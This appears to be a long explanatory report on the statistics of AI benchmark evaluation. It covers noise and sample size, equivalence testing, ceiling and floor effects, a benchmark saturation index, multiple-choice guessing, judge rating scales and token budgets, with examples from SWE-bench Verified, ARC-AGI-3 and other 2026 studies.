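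A similar tie appears at the top of a coding benchmark from the freelance-talent company Toptal. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, gave seven models 100 software tasks and ran each model five times per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. A paired bootstrap gave an interval of −1.4 to +9.7 points for the 3.6-point lead. Judging from the width of that interval, detecting a true gap of 3.6 points with 80% power would take nearly 500 tasks of the same kind. The 100 tasks easily separated both leaders from the third-place model, 17 points further down.

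Cuadron and Gupta counted the separated pairs on other leaderboards that, like theirs, give coding models a series of requests on the same program. None of these had published results for each task, so they had to treat the scores as separate samples.

| Leaderboard | Items | Pairs separated | Pairs separated in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone | 98 | 9 of 105 | 0 of 10 |
| SlopCodeBench, strict score | 196 | 27 of 105 | 0 of 10 |
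| SlopCodeBench, isolated score | 196 | 46 of 105 | 0 of 10 |
| BOBA-Bench (McNemar's test) | 280 | 26 of 45 | 7 of 10 |

BOBA-Bench, in the last row, benefits from McNemar's test, which is more sensitive than the unpaired test used for the other rows. With the unpaired test, it separates 20 of its 45 pairs of models, or 44%, the same share as SlopCodeBench's isolated score. It keeps most of its advantage in the top five, where it separates six of the ten pairs. That may be due as much to the models as to the benchmark, because its two leaders were well ahead of the rest. With Holm's correction, McNemar's test separates 17 of the 45 pairs.

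A small benchmark can distinguish models whose scores are far apart. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compared nine models on about 160 tasks, and 34 of the 36 pairwise gaps remained statistically significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The other two, of 1.2 and 1.9 points, were between models next to each other in the ranking. Much smaller gaps can require far more items. Liu and colleagues calculated that distinguishing two SWE-bench Verified entries one solved issue (0.2 points) apart would take about 734,000 items per entry if each entry were tested on a separate sample, though few people choosing a coding tool need to detect a gap that small.

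### Which noise more items can reduce

Wang distinguishes data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the benchmark, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Miller's formula for the variance of the gap between two models shows how each responds to a larger test:

variance = (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n

Here ω² is how much the true gap between models A and B varies from question to question, σ² is how much a model's score varies between answers to one question, K is the number of answers per question, and n is the number of questions. Adding questions reduces the noise from both ω² and σ², while adding answers per question reduces only the noise from σ². In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest gap detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited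 answers would lower it only to about 6.6.

Whether prediction noise or data noise is larger seems to depend on the comparison. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when two models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, pairing the results and averaging repeated answers cut the gap needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Vrdoljak and colleagues report larger margins from the choice of tasks (3.3 to 5.5 points) than from repeated runs (0.4 to 1.9 points). But their margins are for single models, so they include all the variation in task difficulty, and five runs per task had already averaged out much of the prediction noise. Pairing would also have cancelled less noise than in many of Wang's comparisons, because their two leading models often did well on different tasks.

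Miller advises against setting a model's temperature (the randomness of its word choices) to zero to get steady results with less computation. At zero, a model that would otherwise answer a question correctly 60% of the time may always get it right, and one that would otherwise succeed 40% of the time may always fail. In his example, the total variance stays the same, but all of it becomes data noise, which repeated answers cannot reduce.

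Adding questions reduces noise less when the questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error tripled, so the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

Prompt wording is a separate source of noise. In a small side experiment by Epstein with 15 items, ten models gave consistent answers to reworded questions between 67% and 93% of the time, whereas two identical runs of one model agreed on 97% of results. If a benchmark puts every question into the same template, and that template lowers one model's score by two points, adding ten thousand questions in that template will measure the distorted gap very precisely. Detecting the distortion requires testing several templates. Paraphrases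 do not count as new questions, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps all paraphrases of a question together when it resamples. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

### Why overlapping intervals do not show equality

Two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, though people often read the overlap as a tie. If the scores are independent and have the same standard error, a gap of 2.77 standard errors is significant at the 5% level, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.92. In AusClinBench, the intervals of the first and fifth models (87.1–96.0% and 74.9–87.8%) overlap by less than a point, and a simple test of those two scores alone would give a p-value of about 0.01. Choosing that pair out of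 378 after seeing the results would be cherry-picking, so Epstein was right not to claim a difference, but there is little reason in the data to think the two models are equal.

Treating unseparated models as equal also leads to contradictions. AusClinBench does not separate its sixth-ranked model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the third, fourth or fifth, or any of those three from the first two. If unseparated models were equal, Gemini 3.8 Flash would therefore be equal to the first two, but AusClinBench does separate it from them.

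A claim of equality needs an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Before seeing the results, the evaluator decides how large a difference would matter, say two points either way. The evaluator then assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and concludes that the models are equivalent only if the data rule this out in both directions. At the 5% level, this means the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie between −2 and +2. A safety evaluator who only needs to show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one can test one direction, but must still fix the margin in advance.

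Showing that two models are equivalent often takes more data than finding a difference between them. If two models are equal and disagree on 8% of items, showing that they are within two points takes about 1,700 shared items for 80% power. A one-point margin takes about 6,800. ExpertCrowd-SWE's interval of −1.4 to +9.7 is too wide to establish equivalence even within five points.

An equivalence test compares scores, though, so it is easier to pass when the format compresses them. The two strong models from the earlier example are both expected to score above 99% on easy items. With enough of those items, they would pass an equivalence test with a two-point margin, even though harder items would easily show a difference between them.

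## Scores near the top or bottom of the scale

A ceiling effect occurs when models all score so close to the maximum that the differences between them no longer show. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Akhtar and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 first with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 fifth with 98.2%, which is about four failures and nine. Both models therefore solved at least 487 of the problems, and their order depended on the remaining 13 at most.

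The items that strong models still fail are also more likely than average to be faulty. As models improve, they solve the sound items, while items whose answer key or automatic test rejects correct answers tend to stay unsolved. Suppose 25 of the 500 items in a test are faulty in this way. Model A solves 473 of the 475 sound items and scores 94.6%, and model B solves 466 and scores 93.2%. Of A's 27 failures, 25 are on faulty items. If B's training data happened to include the expected answers to ten of the faulty items, B would score 95.2% and rank above A, even though A solves more of the sound items.

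*SimGuide* (2026) shows a benchmark becoming less able to distinguish between methods as the tested model gets stronger. It compares ways of giving a model information about a user's preferences before the model makes a plan, and it ran the same five comparisons on three models. The differences were significant in all five comparisons on Llama 3.3 70B, three on GPT-4o and two on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some differences may really have shrunk, because a stronger model may need less help from a good user profile. But on Claude, three of the methods got perfect scores on 32 to 35 tasks each, which left little room for differences to appear.

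### The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, in August 2024. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove the unfair ones. A model receives an issue's description and the program's code, and passes if its changes satisfy tests it can't see.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the issue never mentions. In another 18.8%, the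 tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a leading model at 80.9% could gain at most 2.7 points. But scores soon went well above that limit. Agentpedia, summarising Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released in June, gives 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. A score of 95.0% means 25 failures, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty problems.

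A very good programmer might guess some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but a model could also have memorised them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't specified in the issue, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark and stopped reporting them. Its evidence shows that models had memorised some tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

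The benchmark could still separate models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, which is 6.4 points behind Fable 5. That gap is more than three standard errors, even if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. It is unclear whether the gap measures skill at programming, skill at guessing what a test requires, or memory.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The scores of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faults inflate scores because the tests accept incomplete fixes. Both benchmarks take their tests from the history of software projects, where programmers wrote them to check one particular change and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

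### From floor to ceiling on ARC-AGI-3

A floor effect, the opposite of a ceiling effect, occurs when models fail nearly every item. The comparison then depends on their few successes, some of which may come from luck, a shortcut or a leaked answer. A model can also improve a great deal without passing any more items.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, went from one end of the scale to the other in about six months. The benchmark has 135 game-like environments with no instructions, so an AI agent must work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1% for both models. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* gives the human baseline as 100%, so the low scores can't be due to impossible games.

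| Date (2026) | Model | With OpenAI's adapter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 0.18% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | No | 0.43% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | No | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December score from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

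Scores were low partly because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes two settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress its long history of play. With both on, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The adapter in the table also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points.

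The adapter's score is not necessarily the "right" one. Buntz (2026), writing in *Research & Development World*, describes the standard harness as provider-neutral, which matters to anyone comparing models from different companies. But with the adapter, both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra are at the ceiling, and an evaluator learns almost nothing about which is better from 100% against 99.9%. On the same games, the standard set-up left GPT-6 Astra plenty of room to improve.

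Scores on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, rose more slowly. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6%, and the winning entry in that year's competition, which restricts computing power, scored 24.03%. According to Faisal, the 2026 winner reached 91.25% on the private questions and four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used an open model and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors and no internet access.

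### Saturation and stagnation

The top models can also have similar scores well below the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call such a benchmark *stagnated* rather than saturated. For example, the top five models on LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, scored around 79% and were only 1.1 points apart.

A benchmark whose scores have stagnated can start to separate models again without any change to the test. Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example. This cannot happen at a true ceiling, because a better model cannot score any higher.

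Strong statistical evidence that models are equal does not show that they are good. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated ten models' answers to 62 questions for faithfulness to an expert's reference answer. Eight of the models averaged only 1.8 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. With the ratings converted to percentages, equivalence tests put every pair of those eight within five percentage points. The other two models averaged about 3, so the scale had room for better answers. Since a good answer can differ from the reference, the eight models might differ in ways these ratings missed.

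A fixed score is a poor way to define saturation. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when more than half of the models tested score above 80%. SNIPS, a test of sorting smart-home requests into seven types, meets this definition because 32 of 41 models score above 80%. But a model that scores 81% is easy to tell apart from one that scores 99%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that no raw score can serve as a universal threshold, because saturation depends on whether the gaps between models exceed the noise.

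### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues built an index on that principle. It uses the scores of the first and fifth models on a leaderboard, *s*₁ and *s*₅, as fractions between 0 and 1, and takes four steps:

1. Shrink the number of items, *n*, to an effective number: n_eff = n^α, where α is 0.5 by default.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap: SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff).
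3. Divide the gap by its standard error to get the normalised range: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: index = e^(−R²).

An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the noise. The researchers call saturation very low below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or more.

Suppose the first model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on 1,000 items. With the default exponent, the effective number of items is √1,000, or about 31.6. The standard error is √(0.1126 / 31.6) ≈ 0.060, so R is 0.02 / 0.060 ≈ 0.34 and the index is about 0.89, near the top of the "high" category. With the same scores and items but an exponent of 1, all 1,000 items count. The standard error falls to 0.0106, R rises to 1.88, and the index drops to about 0.03, which is "low".

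With the default exponent, the gap between two models must be very large to count as significant. If the leader scores 95%, a fifth model 2.1 points behind would differ significantly from it under the ordinary standard error, but under the default it would have to fall to about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want a few enormous ones to dominate. Related questions carry less information than independent ones, but the default reduces precision far more than this justifies. Miller's correction for shared passages left the reading test DROP with the precision of about 1,000 independent questions, whereas the default exponent leaves it with that of 98.

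An exponent of 1 has a problem too. The index picks out the highest and lowest of five scores, and luck spreads five scores further apart than two. If five equally good models took separate samples of items, the first and fifth would typically end up about 1.6 standard errors apart. The index would then be about 0.08, and a benchmark that couldn't separate any of them would count as having low saturation. (Models normally answer the same items, which makes the spread smaller.)

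The paper works through five benchmarks. The last column below applies an exponent of 1 to the same figures.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
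| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues found the same pattern across all 60 benchmarks in their sample. The two exponents ranked the benchmarks similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same category. Since a larger exponent can't raise the index, the other 49 must all have moved to a lower category. The researchers reasonably point to the stable ranking, and the index is useful for comparing how saturated benchmarks are. But the number of benchmarks classed as "saturated" depends heavily on the exponent, which the data do not determine.

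The index also doesn't measure how much room remains for improvement, which is half of the definition of saturation, because it treats the best observed score as the ceiling. Scores of 51% and 49% on 1,000 items give an index of 0.98, higher than the 0.89 for 95% and 93%, because luck affects scores more in the middle of the scale. A high index therefore shows that the leading models' scores are close together, and readers have to look at the scores themselves to tell saturation from stagnation.

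### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that were clearly scored, widely used and had recent results, then added others to fill gaps, ending with 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions.

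With the default exponent, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The exact count deserves little weight for the reasons above. The comparisons between kinds of benchmark are more useful, though several are weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

**Age.** Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but in a regression that considered many properties together, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks have had more time to leak into training data, and developers have had more time to optimise against them. The study doesn't show which of these matters, or whether models have simply become better at the tasks.

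Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index formula includes the number of items. Scores of 95% and 93% give an index of 0.97 with 100 items, 0.89 with 1,000 and 0.70 with 10,000. More items reduce noise, as the section on sample size explained, but this correlation adds little evidence that large benchmarks stay useful for longer.

**Private questions.** Some benchmarks hide their questions to keep them out of training data. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and the paper rejects the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study had almost no power to detect a protective effect. If private benchmarks had the same 48% chance of high saturation as the whole sample, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four was highly saturated. Even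 that result would not have been significant in a simple count at the usual 5% level.

Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, and the paper's abstract presents expert curation as making benchmarks more resilient. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were also older. The researchers report that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated even at comparable ages, though they still warn that age confounds the comparison. Experts may also write harder questions, in which case an evaluator could get the same benefit from harder questions written by anyone.

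Age also complicates other results. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. The 40 benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than the 20 without, but they were also older, and people have had longer to find their faults. Benchmarks with closed and open answer formats were similar in age, and the study found no meaningful difference in saturation between them.

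All of these results depend on public leaderboards, which can miss the newest models. Developers often stop reporting a benchmark when it no longer makes their models look good or sets them apart. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, although Indian models have their strongest results on those two benchmarks. The paper warns that a developer might omit a score for reasons of cost or marketing. As a result, the "top five" on an old benchmark may be last year's models, and weaker models can't be compared with the newest ones on a test that could still measure the weaker models well.

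### When a ceiling means mastery

When scores bunch near the top of a valid test, that can be good news, because the models may have mastered the task and the test then has no need to separate them. Akhtar and colleagues consider a saturated benchmark with known faults the worst case, because it can make people falsely confident that a question about capability is settled.

An evaluator can look for evidence that models have mastered a benchmark by examining the items they still fail. If almost all of these have wrong answer keys or unfair tests, the models have solved nearly every sound item. If the failed items are sound and share some feature, such as length or an unusual topic, the models still have a weakness that can't be seen in the average score. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems it examined, but the other 56 had none, so models at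 that time still had real problems left to solve.

Testing a model on new items of the same kind can show whether its success depends on memory. A model that has mastered the task should score about as well on the new items as on the old ones, and a large drop would suggest that it had memorized the old ones. The new items need to be about as difficult as the old ones, or a drop could just mean that they are harder.

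Harder items can show whether the old test missed a difference between models. Stricter scoring can too, as long as it still measures the same ability. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Fable 5 passed the basic tests on 46.5% of tasks, but only 29.1% when its solutions also had to satisfy a judge of taste and a set of design preferences. GPT-5.5 led the basic ranking with 56.8% but fell to 15.9% under the stricter standard, the lowest of the four models listed.

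These results are good evidence that scoring 95% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model has mastered software engineering. They are weaker evidence that the benchmark failed to detect a difference between models in the ability it tests, because writing code that experienced engineers like is partly a separate skill.

The older model BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on SNIPS, which involves sorting requests into seven smart-home categories, although its aggregate score across the study's datasets was only 0.208 out of 1. A high score on SNIPS may well show that a model can sort these requests, but it is poor evidence of a general ability to recognise what users want if a model that does so badly elsewhere can achieve it.

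Models that have mastered a task may still differ in efficiency. On ARC-AGI-3, action counts and running costs could separate two models that both finish every game. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. It cost about $19,000 to run with the adapter and $26,000 without it.

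## Multiple choice, coarse scoring and limits on output

Even a test with plenty of well-chosen questions can narrow the gap between two models because of how it collects and marks their answers. Guessing is the simplest case. Suppose model A knows the answers to 40% of the questions and model B knows 60%. If they write their own answers, they score 40% and 60%. If they choose from four options and pick at random when they don't know, A also gets a quarter of the remaining questions right and scores 55%, while B scores 70%.

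| Answer format | Model A | Model B | Gap (points) | Items needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 40% | 60% | 20 | 94 |
| Ten options | 46% | 64% | 18 | 116 |
| Four options | 55% | 70% | 15 | 159 |
| Two options | 70% | 80% | 10 | 290 |

With *k* options, the gap shrinks to (1 − 1/*k*) of its original size. The last column uses the formula from the section on sample size, for 80% power with separate samples.

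Some evaluators correct for guessing by rescaling scores so that chance performance becomes zero. This turns 55% and 70% back into 40% and 60%, but it increases the random error by the same factor as the gap between the scores, so the test still needs 159 items.

### Elimination and cues in the options

Models can sometimes rule out wrong options even when they don't know the answer. If A and B can both rule out two of the four options whenever they don't know the answer, the four-option test separates them no better than a two-option test would.

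*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models gain from ruling out options. The study grouped multiple-choice questions and pooled each group's options, so that five questions about one passage, for example, shared a single list of 20. The model then had to match each question with its answer. Each wrong option was plausible for at least one question in the group, so ruling out a few helped much less.

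On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, the strongest of 11 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell from 95.5% to 92.3%. The weakest, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 70.4% to 46.7%, so the gap between them grew from 25 points to 46. If Qwen2.5-7B had reliably answered some questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest, it would have lost only about 8 points rather than 24.

The longer prompts alone don't explain the drop. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, keeping the list just as long, every model scored at least as well as on the original multiple-choice questions.

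Pooling also separated some strong models. On RACE, a set of school reading exams, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 96.3% and 95.8% with ordinary multiple choice, but 92.9% and 86.3% with pooled options. But on the science questions of GPQA, the gap between the highest and lowest scores stayed at about 58 points, because the weakest models were already close to chance and their scores could not fall much. All the models answered with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level, so the effect could differ for models that reason at length.

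The options can also contain cues to the right answer. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. The extra options in MMLU-Pro therefore lowered the score a model could get by random guessing, but not the score it could get from cues. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of those options, and the researchers suspect that wrong options written by language models are easier to spot.

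These scores show that the cues exist, but not that models rely on them when they can read the question. Without the special training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

### Comparing multiple choice with written answers

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching instead of multiple choice. The tested model sees only the question and writes an answer, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than judging it without one.

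They first tried it on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check written answers reliably. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Answer matching reached 0.97 even with a very small model as the matcher, while multiple choice reached only 0.26. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, a model had received credit for a problem it could not solve without the options.

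On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points when models had to write their answers, and the best model tested scored about 60%, which leaves future models more room to improve. A drop of 20 points for every model wouldn't separate today's models any better, because the gaps between them would stay the same. The changes in ranking that the researchers found are more relevant, because they show that some models depended on the answer options more than others.

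Removing the answer options doesn't always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked chatbots one day's news questions with and without options, which gave 850 pairs of results. Without options, accuracy fell by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-4o-mini, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

Removing the options also limits which questions an evaluator can use, because many make no sense without them or have several defensible answers. Chandak and colleagues dropped more than half of their questions for such reasons, and those that remained leaned towards science and mathematics.

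### Why open formats saturate too

Akhtar and colleagues compared 28 benchmarks that use closed formats, such as multiple choice, with 31 that use open ones, and did not find that the closed ones saturated sooner. One might expect them to if guessing compresses scores. The researchers warn benchmark makers not to assume that switching to open answers will keep a benchmark useful for longer.

The study compared different benchmarks, not the same questions in two formats. The makers of a multiple-choice test can offset guessing with harder questions, and an open-format test can be easy. The groups were also small, so a simple comparison would have 80% power only if the shares of saturated benchmarks in the two groups differed by more than 35 percentage points.

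Guessing also changes the saturation index very little when scores are high. In the earlier example, the first and fifth models scored 95% and 93% on 1,000 items, which gave an index of 0.89. If the items had four options and the models guessed at random on the items they had missed, they would score 96.25% and 94.75% on average. The gap would shrink by a quarter, but the index would rise only to 0.92.

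The advice from Akhtar and colleagues is probably still right. Written answers can widen the gap between two models' scores today, but both models can still improve until they reach the test's ceiling.

### Pass marks, ratings and averages

Pass/fail scoring ignores partial progress. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes). With a smaller budget, pass/fail scoring would therefore have given every model zero, however many of the steps it had completed.

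Counting completed steps can separate those models. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this attack and a shorter one, and found that each generation outperformed the one before. But the steps may not be equally hard, so a lead of four steps can reflect a larger difference in ability at one point in the attack than at another.

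Ratings lose information through rounding. Suppose every answer from one model deserves 4.1 out of 5 and every answer from another deserves 4.4. A judge who gives whole numbers will rate them all 4, however many answers there are. If each model's answers instead vary evenly by up to half a point above or below those ratings, 10% of the first model's answers and 40% of the second's will round up to 5, and the averages will again be 4.1 and 4.4. Rounding loses the most information when the answers are all about equally good.

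A longer scale doesn't help much if the judge uses only part of it. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three language models rate 15,406 answers. Two or more answers tied for best on 77–78% of prompts with a simple accept-or-reject verdict, 60–66% with a five-point scale, and 40–47% with a scale from 0 to 100. The judges used at most 37 of the 101 possible scores, mostly multiples of five, so the long scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, which used about 20 different scores and tied 67% of pairs. When asked to compare two answers directly, GPT-5 nearly always chose one, and its choices recovered differences that the scores had missed.

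A finer scale can reveal real differences or add only noise, depending on the judge. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) asked 12 language models to rate the two answers in each pair separately, then checked whether the answer GPT-4 preferred got the higher rating. The table shows the results for two of these judges.

| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower | Correct if a coin toss breaks ties |
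|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |

When the rating scale had ten points instead of five, Llama 70B broke many ties, most of them in the right direction. InternLM2.5 20B broke more ties than Llama, but about half of them in the wrong direction. Its ratings looked more informative on the longer scale but were still hardly better than chance.

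Some researchers choose a scale because raters agree on it, which is a good reason only if the ratings still vary. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that people and language models agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10. But raters could use fractions on every scale, so this result concerns the range of numbers and not how finely it is divided. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, compared scales of five to ten points and chose five for its two safety categories, as a compromise between expressiveness and consistency between judges.

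Similar average scores can also hide opposite strengths. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS 20B scored 51.0% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 50.0% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The paper's McNemar statistic implies that GPT-OSS alone was right on about 26 questions and Llama alone on about 24. A few of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, so an evaluator would have to compare results by topic, or repeat the test, to learn whether each model is better at something.

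Plain accuracy also doesn't measure how a model behaves when no right answer is available. Eltahir and colleagues removed the correct answers to two of every five questions from the pooled list and told models to write "none" where the answer was missing. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were about equally accurate on the remaining questions, at 75.0% and 75.3%, but Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 28% of the unanswerable questions and Flash-Lite answered 70%.

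### Limits on replies, reasoning and tokens

Evaluators may also cap the length of a model's reply, switch off its reasoning, deny it tools such as a calculator or a web browser, or stop it after a certain number of tokens. Any of these limits can remove a stronger model's advantage if that advantage comes from checking its work or trying a second approach.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson tested four open models with seven token limits, from 64 to 4,096, and counted unfinished answers as wrong. On MATH-500, Llama 3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 19.4 points at 512 tokens and by 15.1 at 1,024. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS led by 3.7 points, though that lead wasn't statistically significant. Somewhere between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, their scores must have been about equal, and an evaluator who tested only at that limit would have reported a tie.

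When output is limited, a model's score depends partly on how much it writes. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen-3 32B ran out on 59.7% of the GPQA Diamond questions, while Llama 3.3 70B ran out on 0.5%. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS had the best overall score at that limit, but Qwen-3 was the most accurate on the problems that all four models finished. Which model is better for a user depends on whether their application has such a limit. Comparing models only on the problems they all finish isn't neutral either, because those problems are likely to be the easier ones.

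The same issue arises with stronger models, even though their budgets are much larger. In an AISI-led study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the limits well above those that evaluators typically use and let models submit answers repeatedly. The average score rose by 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam. It rose by only 0.3 on both HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and SWE-Bench Pro.

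The gains on the first two benchmarks varied greatly between models, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. Some of the gain came from evaluators telling models after each submission whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

AISI found that larger token budgets also widened the gap between newer and older models on its cybersecurity tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 80% reliability. When the budget was raised from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, one recent model's estimated horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and that of the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

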